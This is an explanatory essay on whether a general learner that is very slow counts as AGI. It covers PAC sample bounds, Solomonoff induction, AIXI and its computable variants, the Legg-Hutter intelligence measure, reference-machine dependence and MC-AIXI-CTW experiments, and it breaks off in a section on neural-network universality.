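# Does a general learner count as general intelligence? Efficiency, thresholds and the definition of AGI

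## The argument that a crude AGI already exists, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle many kinds of problem, unlike a chess or translation program, which handles one. Researchers disagree about what a machine must do to count as an AGI, and a simple puzzle illustrates much of the disagreement. A programmer can write, in a few hundred lines, a program that in principle learns any pattern a computer could generate. It contains nothing about chess, weather or French, yet given enough time and memory it could work out the regularities of all three. In practice it achieves almost nothing, because it searches the possible explanations far too slowly. Is it a slow AGI, or not an AGI at all?

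According to the first answer, the program is a crude AGI, meaning it is an AGI in kind but performs far below a human. The claim that a crude AGI already exists came up in 2014 in the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a LessWrong forum post. Whether the claim is right depends a good deal on what "learn", "any" and "can" mean. Learning theory has fairly exact terms for these.

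### A learner and its hypotheses

A learner, in this theory, is a procedure that takes examples and outputs a rule for new cases. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give the example of someone new to papayas who records the colour and softness of some of them, and whether each tasted good. The person wants a rule that predicts taste from these two features.

Suppose every papaya is either green or yellow and either hard or soft. That makes four kinds of papaya, and since a rule labels each kind tasty or not tasty, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The learner tries three papayas and finds that the soft yellow one is tasty, but the soft green and hard green ones are not. Only two rules fit these results, "tasty if yellow" and "tasty if yellow and soft". They differ only on hard yellow papayas, which the learner has not tried, so the three examples cannot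 show which rule is right.

The learner needs another reason to choose a rule. It might consider only rules that use a single feature. Then "tasty if yellow" is the only one that fits, and the learner will predict that the hard yellow papaya is tasty. It might instead keep all 16 rules and prefer whichever fitting rule takes fewer words to state, which leads to the same prediction. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it can choose from. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well. Leaving rules out and ranking them are both forms of bias, and either can mislead. If hard papayas taste bad whatever their colour, both learners will be wrong about the untried fruit.

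### Why a huge class need not demand much data

Under favourable conditions, a learner with vastly more candidate hypotheses does not need vastly more examples. Suppose that the examples are drawn at random and independently from the same source as the test cases, that the labels contain no errors, and that some hypothesis in the class gets every case right. The learner may pick any hypothesis that fits all the examples it has seen. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses in the class, m the number of examples, ε the error rate we will tolerate, and δ the chance we will accept of picking a hypothesis with a higher error rate.

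Take a bad rule, meaning one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. Its chance of fitting a single random example is below 1 − ε, so its chance of fitting all m of them is below (1 − ε)^m, which is itself no more than e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad rules, and the chance that even one of them survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ, and solving for m, gives

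m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The number of examples needed depends on the size of the hypothesis class only through its logarithm. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses (more than 10³⁰), as many as there are 100-bit strings, about 723 examples are enough to ensure an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. This figure is (ln|H| + ln(1/0.05))/0.1, or about (69.3 + 3.0)/0.1. Going from 100 bits to 200 squares the number of hypotheses but raises the number of examples only to about 1,416. Each new example eliminates, on average, at least a tenth of the remaining hypotheses whose error exceeds 10%, so even a very large number of them shrinks quickly.

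The formula covers only the number of examples, though, and leaves out the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. A brute-force search, which tries candidate rules one after another with no guidance as to which are promising, would take about 40 trillion years to check all 2¹⁰⁰ at a billion rules a second. That is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A learner can therefore have high sample efficiency (how few examples or trials it needs to reach a given performance) but very low computational efficiency (how little computing time and memory it needs).

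A huge class also differs from a class that contains every possible rule. If 100 yes-or-no features describe each papaya, there are 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of papaya. The class of all possible rules about them then has 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ members, and the same formula gives a sample size about seven times the number of kinds of papaya. A learner that treats all those rules alike cannot choose among the ones that fit its examples, like the papaya taster with two surviving rules. So a learner with a very wide class still needs a strong inductive bias.

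### What an "unspecified" hypothesis class might be

Descriptions of general learners often leave the hypothesis class open, or call it unspecified, and readers can take this in three quite different ways.

The hypothesis class may be fixed but vast. A rule is computable if some program gives the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. Some rules are not computable. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A programming language or machine is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory. C and Python are Turing-complete in this idealised sense, so every computable rule can be written as a program in either language. A universal learner is one whose hypothesis class contains every computable rule. It is the extreme case of a generic learner, which is any learning procedure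 not built for one particular subject, whatever its speed or skill.

*Universal Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, describes how a universal learner can predict the next item in a sequence. The learner blends the predictions of all the models in what the slides call the "largest possible" class. Each model starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that model, so every extra bit halves the starting weight. After each observation, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model had assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights. AIXI, an idealised agent, combines a predictor like this with a procedure for choosing actions. The class of models is fully specified, and the starting weights are a definite inductive bias in favour of short programs.

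On another reading, the class H is left for the designer to specify. The instruction "Choose the rule in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the data" can be applied to papayas, tumours or loan applications, but it can't be run until someone specifies H, and the resulting learner covers only what H contains. Much of its apparent generality therefore comes from the designer. A similar complaint is still made about AI today. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview page from the engineering society, reports one assessment that current systems depend on people to pose the problem, choose the network's design and prepare the data.

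The learner may instead widen the class of rules it considers. A papaya learner could begin with single-feature rules and admit two-feature rules only when no simpler one fits. In the single-author preprint *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) doubts that this leads very far. He argues that the informational structure of any finite agent limits which goals it can efficiently learn to achieve in a complex environment, and that the agent can get past those limits only through slow evolutionary change or blind search. This is not an established result. Whether or not he is right, the rules that a fixed widening procedure could ever reach already form a class, settled in advance. Widening searches that class in a particular order, which may greatly affect how fast the learner finds a rule but not which rules it can eventually reach.

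The argument that a crude AGI already exists relies on a learner that searches a fixed, vast class of hypotheses. A learning method that leaves this class unspecified is not yet a program that could be an AGI of any sort. A learner that widens its own class is either a universal learner with an unusual search order or something narrower than a universal learner.

### Three senses of "can learn anything"

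Even with the class fixed, "can learn anything" is ambiguous, and this ambiguity prolongs the dispute more than any factual disagreement does.

A learner is general in the weakest sense if it can represent every rule, meaning that whichever rule is true, some hypothesis in its class expresses it. Any Turing-complete language has this property even before anyone writes a program in it. The property doesn't depend on whether the learner ever finds the right hypothesis.

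A stronger sense is that the learner finds the right rule in the limit. One such learner goes through a list of candidate rules in a fixed order and always holds the earliest one that agrees with all the data so far. It will eventually reach the right rule and keep it, provided that every candidate returns an answer, the right rule is on the list, and the data eventually contradict every wrong rule ahead of it. But nothing indicates when the learner has reached the right rule, and there is no limit, fixed in advance, on how long that may take.

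The strongest sense is that the learner finds the right rule, or one close enough, within stated limits on examples, computing time and memory. These senses differ greatly for the class of 2¹⁰⁰ rules. A brute-force learner can represent every rule in that class, and 723 examples are enough for it to find a good one if it runs for long enough. But it will almost certainly fail to find one within a human lifetime, or even the lifetime of the sun.

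### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud about the danger of new arms races, uses the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud defined "advanced" AGI as machines that at least equal the human brain "in complexity and speed", can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used for almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. He did not require them to be conscious. The earliest known definition therefore included speed, although Gubrud was defining advanced AGI and did not say what a less advanced kind would be.

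The term spread by another route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad capabilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends asking for a less controversial title, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". TIME likewise credits Gubrud with the first use and Legg with an independent one. Goertzel avoided the existing phrase "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds.

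The new term was meant to contrast with narrow AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers felt their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines by concentrating on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, regarded the term as a pejorative that dismissed everyone else's work as frivolous, and she points out that some of the narrow goals later helped to advance the field. The term distinguished systems by breadth but did not specify how well, or how fast, a broad system had to perform, which leaves room to argue that a crude AGI already exists.

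### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence is the ability to learn across a sufficiently wide class of environments.
2. A certain program has that ability.
3. Being slow or weak does not remove an ability.
4. So that program is an AGI.

The conclusion follows only if "ability" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means the power to represent every rule, premise 2 is trivially true of some programs, but premise 1 becomes absurd, since a Python interpreter would be generally intelligent before anyone gave it a program to run. If it means finding the right rule in the limit, premise 3 holds, because no finite slowness changes what happens in the limit, and the argument depends entirely on premise 1. If it means learning within a budget, premise 1 is much closer to what people ordinarily mean, but premise 3 is false for any program slow enough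 to exceed the budget, and premise 2 has to be tested by experiment. The argument is most persuasive when a reader takes "ability" to mean learning within a budget in premise 1 and finding the right rule in the limit in premise 2.

Objections to premise 1 hold that wide learning is the wrong definition, or only part of the right one. IEEE includes the capacity to acquire new skills "efficiently" in its account of generality, but lists as disputed whether an AGI must learn from as few examples as a human. OpenAI's charter, which Scientific American quotes, leaves learning out of its definition and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A program that eventually learns everything but does no useful work would not meet that definition. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence,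 artificial or natural. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. The word "sufficiently" also implies a threshold without stating it. Goertzel himself concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others. Anyone who accepts this has to say how much generality is enough, or stop treating "AGI" as a yes-or-no label.

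Premise 2 faces mathematical objections. An exact universal predictor that weighs all models by program length is not computable, and neither is AIXI, so the "certain program" can only be an approximation, and its defenders have to show how much of the ideal's generality it keeps. The ideal also depends on the choice of reference machine, in effect the language in which programs are written, because that choice affects their length. For pure prediction, changing the machine shifts the guarantees only by a constant. No comparable result was known for AIXI when *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) appeared, and that paper describes unlucky or adversarial choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically. It concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments with more weight on the simpler ones, is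 "entirely subjective". A defender can fairly reply that nobody has to pick a perverse machine, but the program's wide ability is still relative to somebody's choice of machine. Raj would reject premise 2 for any program if the ability has to be efficient.

Premise 3 sounds like common sense, but it fits ordinary usage only up to a point. Someone who takes an hour over every chess move can still play chess, and so can someone who loses every game. But a very short program will eventually recover any 128-bit encryption key by trying every possibility, and no cryptographer would say that the program can break the cipher. A cipher counts as strong when attackers have no method much better than this. The premise also treats slowness and weakness as more separate than they are. A slow learner with a deadline becomes a weak one, because it must act on the best rule it has found so far.

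## Learners that can in principle learn any computable pattern

Ray Solomonoff published the first exact design for a universal learner in 1964. It only predicts sequences. Later researchers built on it to develop an agent that acts, versions a computer could run, and a scale for scoring intelligence. Anyone who says a crude AGI already exists probably means something from this family.

### Solomonoff induction

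The design starts from a reference machine whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s. The learner sees a sequence one bit at a time and predicts each next bit as follows:

1. It gives every program a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth.
2. It discards every program whose output contradicts the bits seen so far.
3. It adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print 1 next, and divides by the weights of all those that print a next bit. The result is its probability that the next bit is 1.

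Infinitely many programs remain at every step, but suppose there were only three, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits, and only the shortest printed 1 next. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the learner gives 1 a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If the next bit is 0, the learner discards the 10-bit program and keeps the other two.

A program's weight, 2^(−length), is the chance of producing that program by choosing each bit with a fair coin flip. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* accordingly defines the starting probability of a sequence as the chance that the machine prints it when given fair coin flips as input.

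The learner needs remarkably little data. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the true sequence, a quantity known as the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and the data never contradict it. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the probabilities that the learner gave to the bits that actually came, their product can therefore never fall below 2^(−K). Taking logarithms, the sum of all the −ln p values is at most K ln 2. For any probability p, (1 − p)² is no more than −½ ln p, and so

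Σ (1 − pₜ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives the bound this way. For an environment that a 100-bit program can generate, the total squared error is at most about 35, however long the sequence runs. By the same reasoning, the learner can make at most 100 wrong guesses, because each time it guesses wrong, it had given the correct bit a probability of at most ½, which at least halves the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct bits.

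Similar results hold when the sequence is partly random. K is then the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The squared error is measured from those probabilities, and its bound gains a constant. If a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would make 1,000 mistakes on average, and K is 100, another of Hutter's bounds limits the universal learner to about 665 more.

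This is better than finding the right rule in the limit, because it caps the number of mistakes. But it doesn't limit when they happen, so the hundredth could come after a billion correct guesses.

No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, because that would require determining which programs will run forever without printing another bit. A computer can improve its estimate by running more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how far the estimate is from the true value.

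### AIXI: the same predictor, with planning

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), extended this predictor to an agent that acts. In each cycle the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The programs are now candidate environments: they take the agent's actions as input and print percepts. AIXI weights them by length as before, discards those that conflict with its history, and uses the rest to plan. In cycle k it picks

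aₖ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−length(q))

The last sum runs over every program q that is consistent with the past and with the future under consideration. The brackets contain the rewards from now until the agent's lifetime ends at cycle m. Each "max" picks the best action, and each Σ before the brackets sums over the percepts that might follow. The formula therefore covers every possible future and assumes that the agent will always choose well. "Argmax" gives the action that makes the total largest.

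AIXI is incomputable because its predictor is, and its planning would be infeasible even with a computable predictor. An agent with two possible actions and two possible percepts that looks 100 cycles ahead has 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) futures to consider.

AIXI's guarantees are also weaker than the predictor's. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of what it did, so AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour but not necessarily those of actions it never tries. Some mistakes also can't be undone. If one of two doors leads to permanent ruin, no learner can find out which by experiment and then use the knowledge. Hutter accepts that no agent can have error bounds like the predictor's, and he expects AIXI to be universally optimal but does not prove it. He also says that a robot cannot start from scratch, since its battery may run flat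 before it has learned to recharge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that nobody would want to ride in a car operated by AIXI, because agents that start out with knowledge of the Earth do better there.

### Versions that a computer could run

The argument for a crude AGI needs a computable method, because the AGI has to be a program. Leonid Levin devised the basic method, now called Levin search, in 1973 for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, giving each a 2^(−length) share of the computing time. It checks whatever they print and stops at the first correct answer. A program stuck in an endless loop can't block the search, because it uses only its own share. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that if an l-bit program can solve the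 problem, the search takes at most about 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its answer.

Levin search becomes a learner if it looks for a program that reproduces the data and then uses that program to predict. Suppose the shortest such program is only 100 bits long, about as much as 12 characters of text, and the computer carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰, the search could take 1.27 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years, even if each trial took a single step. If the program needed a million steps to reproduce the data, the search could take 40 billion years.

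| Length of program | Bound on the predictor's total squared error | Search time at one step per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 21 | 1.2 seconds |
| 80 bits | 28 | 14 days |
| 100 bits | 35 | 40,000 years |
| 120 bits | 42 | 42 billion years |

Making the program 20 bits longer adds 7 to the bound on error and multiplies the search time by about a million. Faster hardware helps little, because doubling a computer's speed lets it handle a program only one bit longer in the same time.

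Hutter gives an example with an even larger gap between the data a learner needs and the computation it needs. The RSA cipher uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. A program that finds them by trial and then decrypts is very short, so AIXI would need very little data to learn it. But running that program on a number of the size used in practice would take far too long to be useful. AIXI's theory accounts only for the data, and Hutter says that separating data from computation made an elegant theory possible.

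Hutter designed AIXItl to take computing time into account. This agent considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Because these estimates could be wrong, AIXItl accepts only programs for which a formal proof, of up to some set length, shows that they never overestimate their reward. Before it starts, it writes out every string of that length and keeps those that are valid proofs. In each cycle, it then runs all the accepted programs and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

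AIXItl does at least as well as any program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per action, as measured by the rewards that the programs can be proved to earn. A program that acts well doesn't count if its reward estimates can't be proved. AIXItl takes about t · 2^l steps per action, after a set-up time that roughly doubles with every extra bit of proof length. With l at 100, a single action would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 steps per second, even if t were 1. Hutter says that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, apart from an "unfortunately very large" constant factor in time. This is perhaps the strongest case for calling an existing design a slow AGI, although it depends on such a program existing and on its reward estimates being provable.

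Another of Hutter's algorithms seems at first to avoid the factor of 2^l. It takes a precise specification of a problem and divides the computer's time among three processes:

- One, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible proofs in search of programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit.
- Another 10% goes to calculating those time limits for the input in question.
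- The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

If t(x) is the proven time limit of any such program on input x, and T(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, then the whole procedure takes at most

5 · t(x) + d · T(x) + c

The multiplier on the running time is only 5, whichever program is fastest. For example, nobody knows whether two n × n tables of numbers can be multiplied in a time proportional to n² log n. If a provably correct method that does this exists, Hutter's algorithm will match its speed to within a factor of 5 on large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered the method.

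But "large enough" can mean extremely large, because the constants c and d are what Hutter calls "tremendous". The constant d grows as 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time limit, and c grows roughly as 2 to the power of the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, c exceeds 10³⁰² steps. The algorithm is also not a learner. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that a problem is "well-defined" if a solution can be formally proved correct, with a time limit that is provably quick to compute. Nobody can specify recognising a cat or comforting a friend in this way, and Hutter says that his theorem is no help at all with poorly specified problems.

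Designs that people have actually run, such as MC-AIXI-CTW, a scaled-down relative of AIXI, avoid these costs by considering far fewer hypotheses.

### A score without a pass mark

If these programs are intelligent to some degree, it would help to be able to say how much. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure based on the same weights. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score an agent π by

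Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. An agent that earns 0.9 in a 10-bit environment adds about 0.0009 to its score, while a perfect result in a 30-bit environment adds about a billionth. The score therefore depends mostly on doing well in many simple environments.

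Legg and Hutter rank several agents on this scale. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. An agent that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table, and usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward, ranks higher. A version that remembers two cycles does better still because it can learn, for instance, that alternating between two actions brings more reward. They place the chess computer Deep Blue below even the simplest table-based agent because it would miss obvious patterns in almost every environment except chess. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

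A weak general learner therefore gets a low Υ score, but Υ has no threshold that separates intelligent agents from the rest, or AGIs from other programs. The human score cannot serve as the threshold because nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter suspect that it might not be very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

The two authors also deliberately left the amount of computation out of the formula. They define an agent as a function from histories to actions, and the environment waits until the agent has acted. A system that needs fewer trials scores higher, but one that needs fewer calculations per trial does not. The measure therefore separates two programs that the phrase "crude AGI" tends to group together. The table-keeper is fast but performs poorly, so it scores low. AIXItl with generous limits is extremely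 slow, but Hutter expects its behaviour to approach AIXI's as the limits grow, which would put its score near the top. By this measure it would be highly intelligent, and it would seem crude only in an environment that didn't wait 40,000 years for its next move.

Because K is incomputable, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to turn Υ into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. That measure would include the time it takes to run the environment, but not the time the agent takes to choose its actions.

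The weights are controversial. Legg and Hutter defend them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Unequal weights are unavoidable, since nobody can give equal weights to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter also cite the unequal weights as their reason for setting aside the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no method beats another when performance is averaged evenly over all problems.

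Υ also combines breadth and skill in one number. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, separates them by defining a general agent as one with similar success across a wide range of tasks. By this definition, an agent that fails at everything is completely general. A universal learner that fails at almost everything could well count as general too, but that would not show that it is intelligent. He also describes grouping tasks by how hard they are to solve, instead of weighting them by program length, and combining the results across levels of difficulty.

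### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on prediction, because a translator program lets one machine run programs written for another. Switching machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to K. With a 1,000-bit translator, the bound on total squared error rises by about 347, which is large for a short sequence but negligible for a long one.

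No such limit exists for agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter show how to choose a machine that makes AIXI follow any computable policy, for example "do nothing". They start from an ordinary machine and add one environment with a very high weight. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

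Suppose the added environment has a weight of ½ and all the others share a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. As long as AIXI follows the policy, the added environment and the others make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. If AIXI deviates, its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. It will therefore follow the policy whenever its expected reward for doing so is more than ε. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI could end up being right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing by coin flip.

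The same trick upsets the intelligence measure:

- If the measure stays fixed and AIXI uses a badly chosen machine, its score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
- If AIXI stays fixed and the measure uses a badly chosen machine, AIXI can score almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. The machine only needs to give most of the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action for ever and rewards any other.
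- For any computable policy, "do nothing" included, some machine gives it very nearly the highest score.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged this dependence in 2007. They expected that changing from one simple machine to another would matter little for highly intelligent agents, and reported that their ranking of simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. This is a reasonable reply to the more extreme examples, but nobody has defined "natural". One attempt sought a stable probability distribution over machines to identify those easiest for others to imitate, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal would allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this moves the choice to the standard machine. The restriction may not exclude much either. With ε at 0.001,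 the obedience-enforcing machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary one, and the translation in the other direction is short if the enforced policy is simple.

A different remedy is to make the agent explore more, since AIXI obeys the threat only because it never tests it. One agent that does this, BayesExp, has an average performance that approaches the best still possible from its current situation, whichever reference machine it uses. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters any more. BayesExp also has to try actions that it believes will very probably lose reward or be dangerous.

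The claim that some design can learn anything is therefore much safer for predictors than for agents.

*Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) tries to remove both AIXI's incomputability and its dependence on a machine. Where AIXI weighs programs, Bennett's agent chooses among sets of rules. It prefers the "weakest" set that fits its examples, meaning the one compatible with the most possible statements. For example, the rules of chess are much weaker than a record of a single game, because they fit every legal game and the record fits only one. A player who has learned the rules can therefore play games they have never seen. Bennett proves that the weaker a rule set is, the more likely it is to carry over to a larger task that includes the one already learned.

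Bennett's proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely and that the agent describes the world in a finite vocabulary, fixed by its hardware. The finite vocabulary makes the method computable, but the agent can consider only finitely many rule sets, so it is not a universal learner. The choice of vocabulary may also bring back some of the arbitrariness that the choice of machine introduced. Bennett defines an AGI as an agent that builds the rule sets most likely to generalise, so his agent qualifies without needing any particular speed or level of skill. The method can still be very slow. A vocabulary of 100 basic propositions allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ statements, so an exhaustive search for the weakest rule set would involve numbers as large as those in Levin search.

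## General learners that have actually been run

Premise 2 of the argument is that a certain program can learn across a wide class of environments. Defenders of this premise often cite MC-AIXI-CTW, which anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer. Veness, Ng and colleagues built it as a computable approximation of AIXI (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009). They replaced AIXI's predictor with context-tree weighting (CTW) and its planner with random, or Monte Carlo (MC), sampling of possible futures.

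### How the agent predicts and plans

The agent turns everything that happens to it into a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Each of its hypotheses is a suffix tree, which determines how many recent bits to use. A small tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last two if it was a 0. This gives three contexts: "1", "10" and "00". For each context, the tree counts the zeros and ones that came next. After a zeros and b ones, it estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), so three ones and one zero give 3.5/5, or 70%.

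The designer sets a maximum depth D, and the agent considers every tree that looks back at most D bits. There are 677 such trees when D is 4, 458,330 when D is 5 and more than 200 billion when D is 6. As in Solomonoff induction, the agent weights each tree by 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits needed to describe the tree's shape, and blends their predictions.

It never has to list the trees. At each point where a tree could either stop or look one bit further back, context-tree weighting calculates

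P = ½ · P(stop here) + ½ · P(branch for 0) · P(branch for 1)

Each P is the probability given to the bits that followed that context. Applied from the deepest contexts upwards, the formula gives exactly the weighted sum over all the trees. A new bit affects only the contexts along one path, so an update takes about D steps, even though the number of trees grows as 2^(2^D). A computer can therefore search this large class of hypotheses exactly and quickly, which is not possible with Levin search.

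To plan, the agent uses its predictor to simulate hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each lasting a set number of cycles. In each cycle, it chooses an action and draws a likely result from the predictor. Early in each simulation it favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried, and after that it acts at random. It then takes the action with the best average outcome across the simulations. Veness and colleagues made the agent act at random much of the time while learning, because calculating the ideal amount of exploration would have taken too much computation.

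### What it learned

The agent was tested on nine small problems without being told the rules of any of them. In Tiger, one door hides gold and the other hides a tiger. The agent can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's one weakness is that it always plays rock again after winning with rock.

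| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds | 1.12 | about 1.08 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds | 0.60 | below 0.67 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 | 0.056 |

The paper gives the best average for Kuhn poker, and those for the other games follow from the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best plan is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper, which gains one point every four rounds on average. The Tiger score is slightly above the best long-run average because Veness and colleagues measured it over only 5,000 cycles, and the agent was a little lucky.

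The agent also did well on three small mazes and on a harder version of Tiger, where it has to sit down to listen and stand up to open a door. On that version, the full agent gained 3.97 points per cycle, while a planner that compared only first actions, without a tree of later choices, lost 0.97. The agent did at least as well as two rival general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem that all three attempted. Active-LZ could not attempt tic-tac-toe because it would have had to go through all 19,683 possible observations in every cycle.

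The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could not see the maze and received only 16 bits per cycle about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

These results are evidence for premise 2, since one method learned nine different problems. But the problems are tiny, and the agent needs a lot of experience. In Kuhn poker it has two actions and receives only six different observations, yet it took five million cycles to learn to play almost perfectly. This is partly because good and mediocre play differ by only a few hundredths of a point per round, which any learner would find hard to detect. The designers also chose the depth of the trees, the planning horizon and the amount of exploration separately for each problem.

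### Which sense of "general" it meets

The agent's hypothesis class is fully specified, and it leaves out some very simple patterns. Suppose a bell rings after one second of silence, then after two, then three, and so on. With 1 for a ring and 0 for a second of silence, the sequence is 01001000100001…, which a program of a few lines can generate. But once the silences are longer than D seconds, the last D bits are all zeros both in the middle of a silence and just before a ring, so a tree of depth D can't tell the two situations apart. The agent will mostly predict silence and miss every later ring, however long it runs. Solomonoff induction would make only a limited number of mistakes on the same sequence.

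Raising D only postpones the problem, so MC-AIXI-CTW is a generic learner but not a universal one. Veness and colleagues argue that its average reward will approach the best possible in environments that depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles, have unchanging rules and allow recovery from any mistake. This is learning in the limit within a restricted class, though they admit that the argument is not completely rigorous. The agent also learned the small test problems within a practical budget, but Veness and colleagues thought it "unrealistic" to expect it to cope with real-world images or sound.

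A programmer who had implemented the agent gave two reasons in an online forum why it would scale badly, and both follow from its design. First, it has trouble connecting events separated by a lot of noise, because its trees always split on the latest bits first. If the next bit depends on the bit 20 places back, and the 19 in between are random, the tree has to split on all 19 before it reaches the one that matters. It then has to learn the same rule separately in each of 2¹⁹ (about half a million) branches. Second, the planner is designed to try every available action at least once. A robot with ten joints and ten settings for each has ten billion possible actions, whereas most of the experiments used between 250 and 2,500 simulated futures per decision. The programmer also guessed that even a planet's worth of computing power would not make the agent superhuman.

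### Neural networks: what they can represent and what training finds

Neural networks are also general learners. A network calculates its output from its input using many adjustable values called weights, and training gradually changes the weights to reduce the error on examples. The same procedure works for photographs, speech and text.

Two kinds of theorem show that, with suitable weights, such networks can compute a very wide range of functions. They don't show that training will find those weights, or how many examples it would need. Universal-approximation theorems prove that a network with enough units can come as close as desired to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Other theorems prove that a family of networks is Turing-complete, which, as *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) explains, means that for any Turing machine, some member of the family can simulate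 it.

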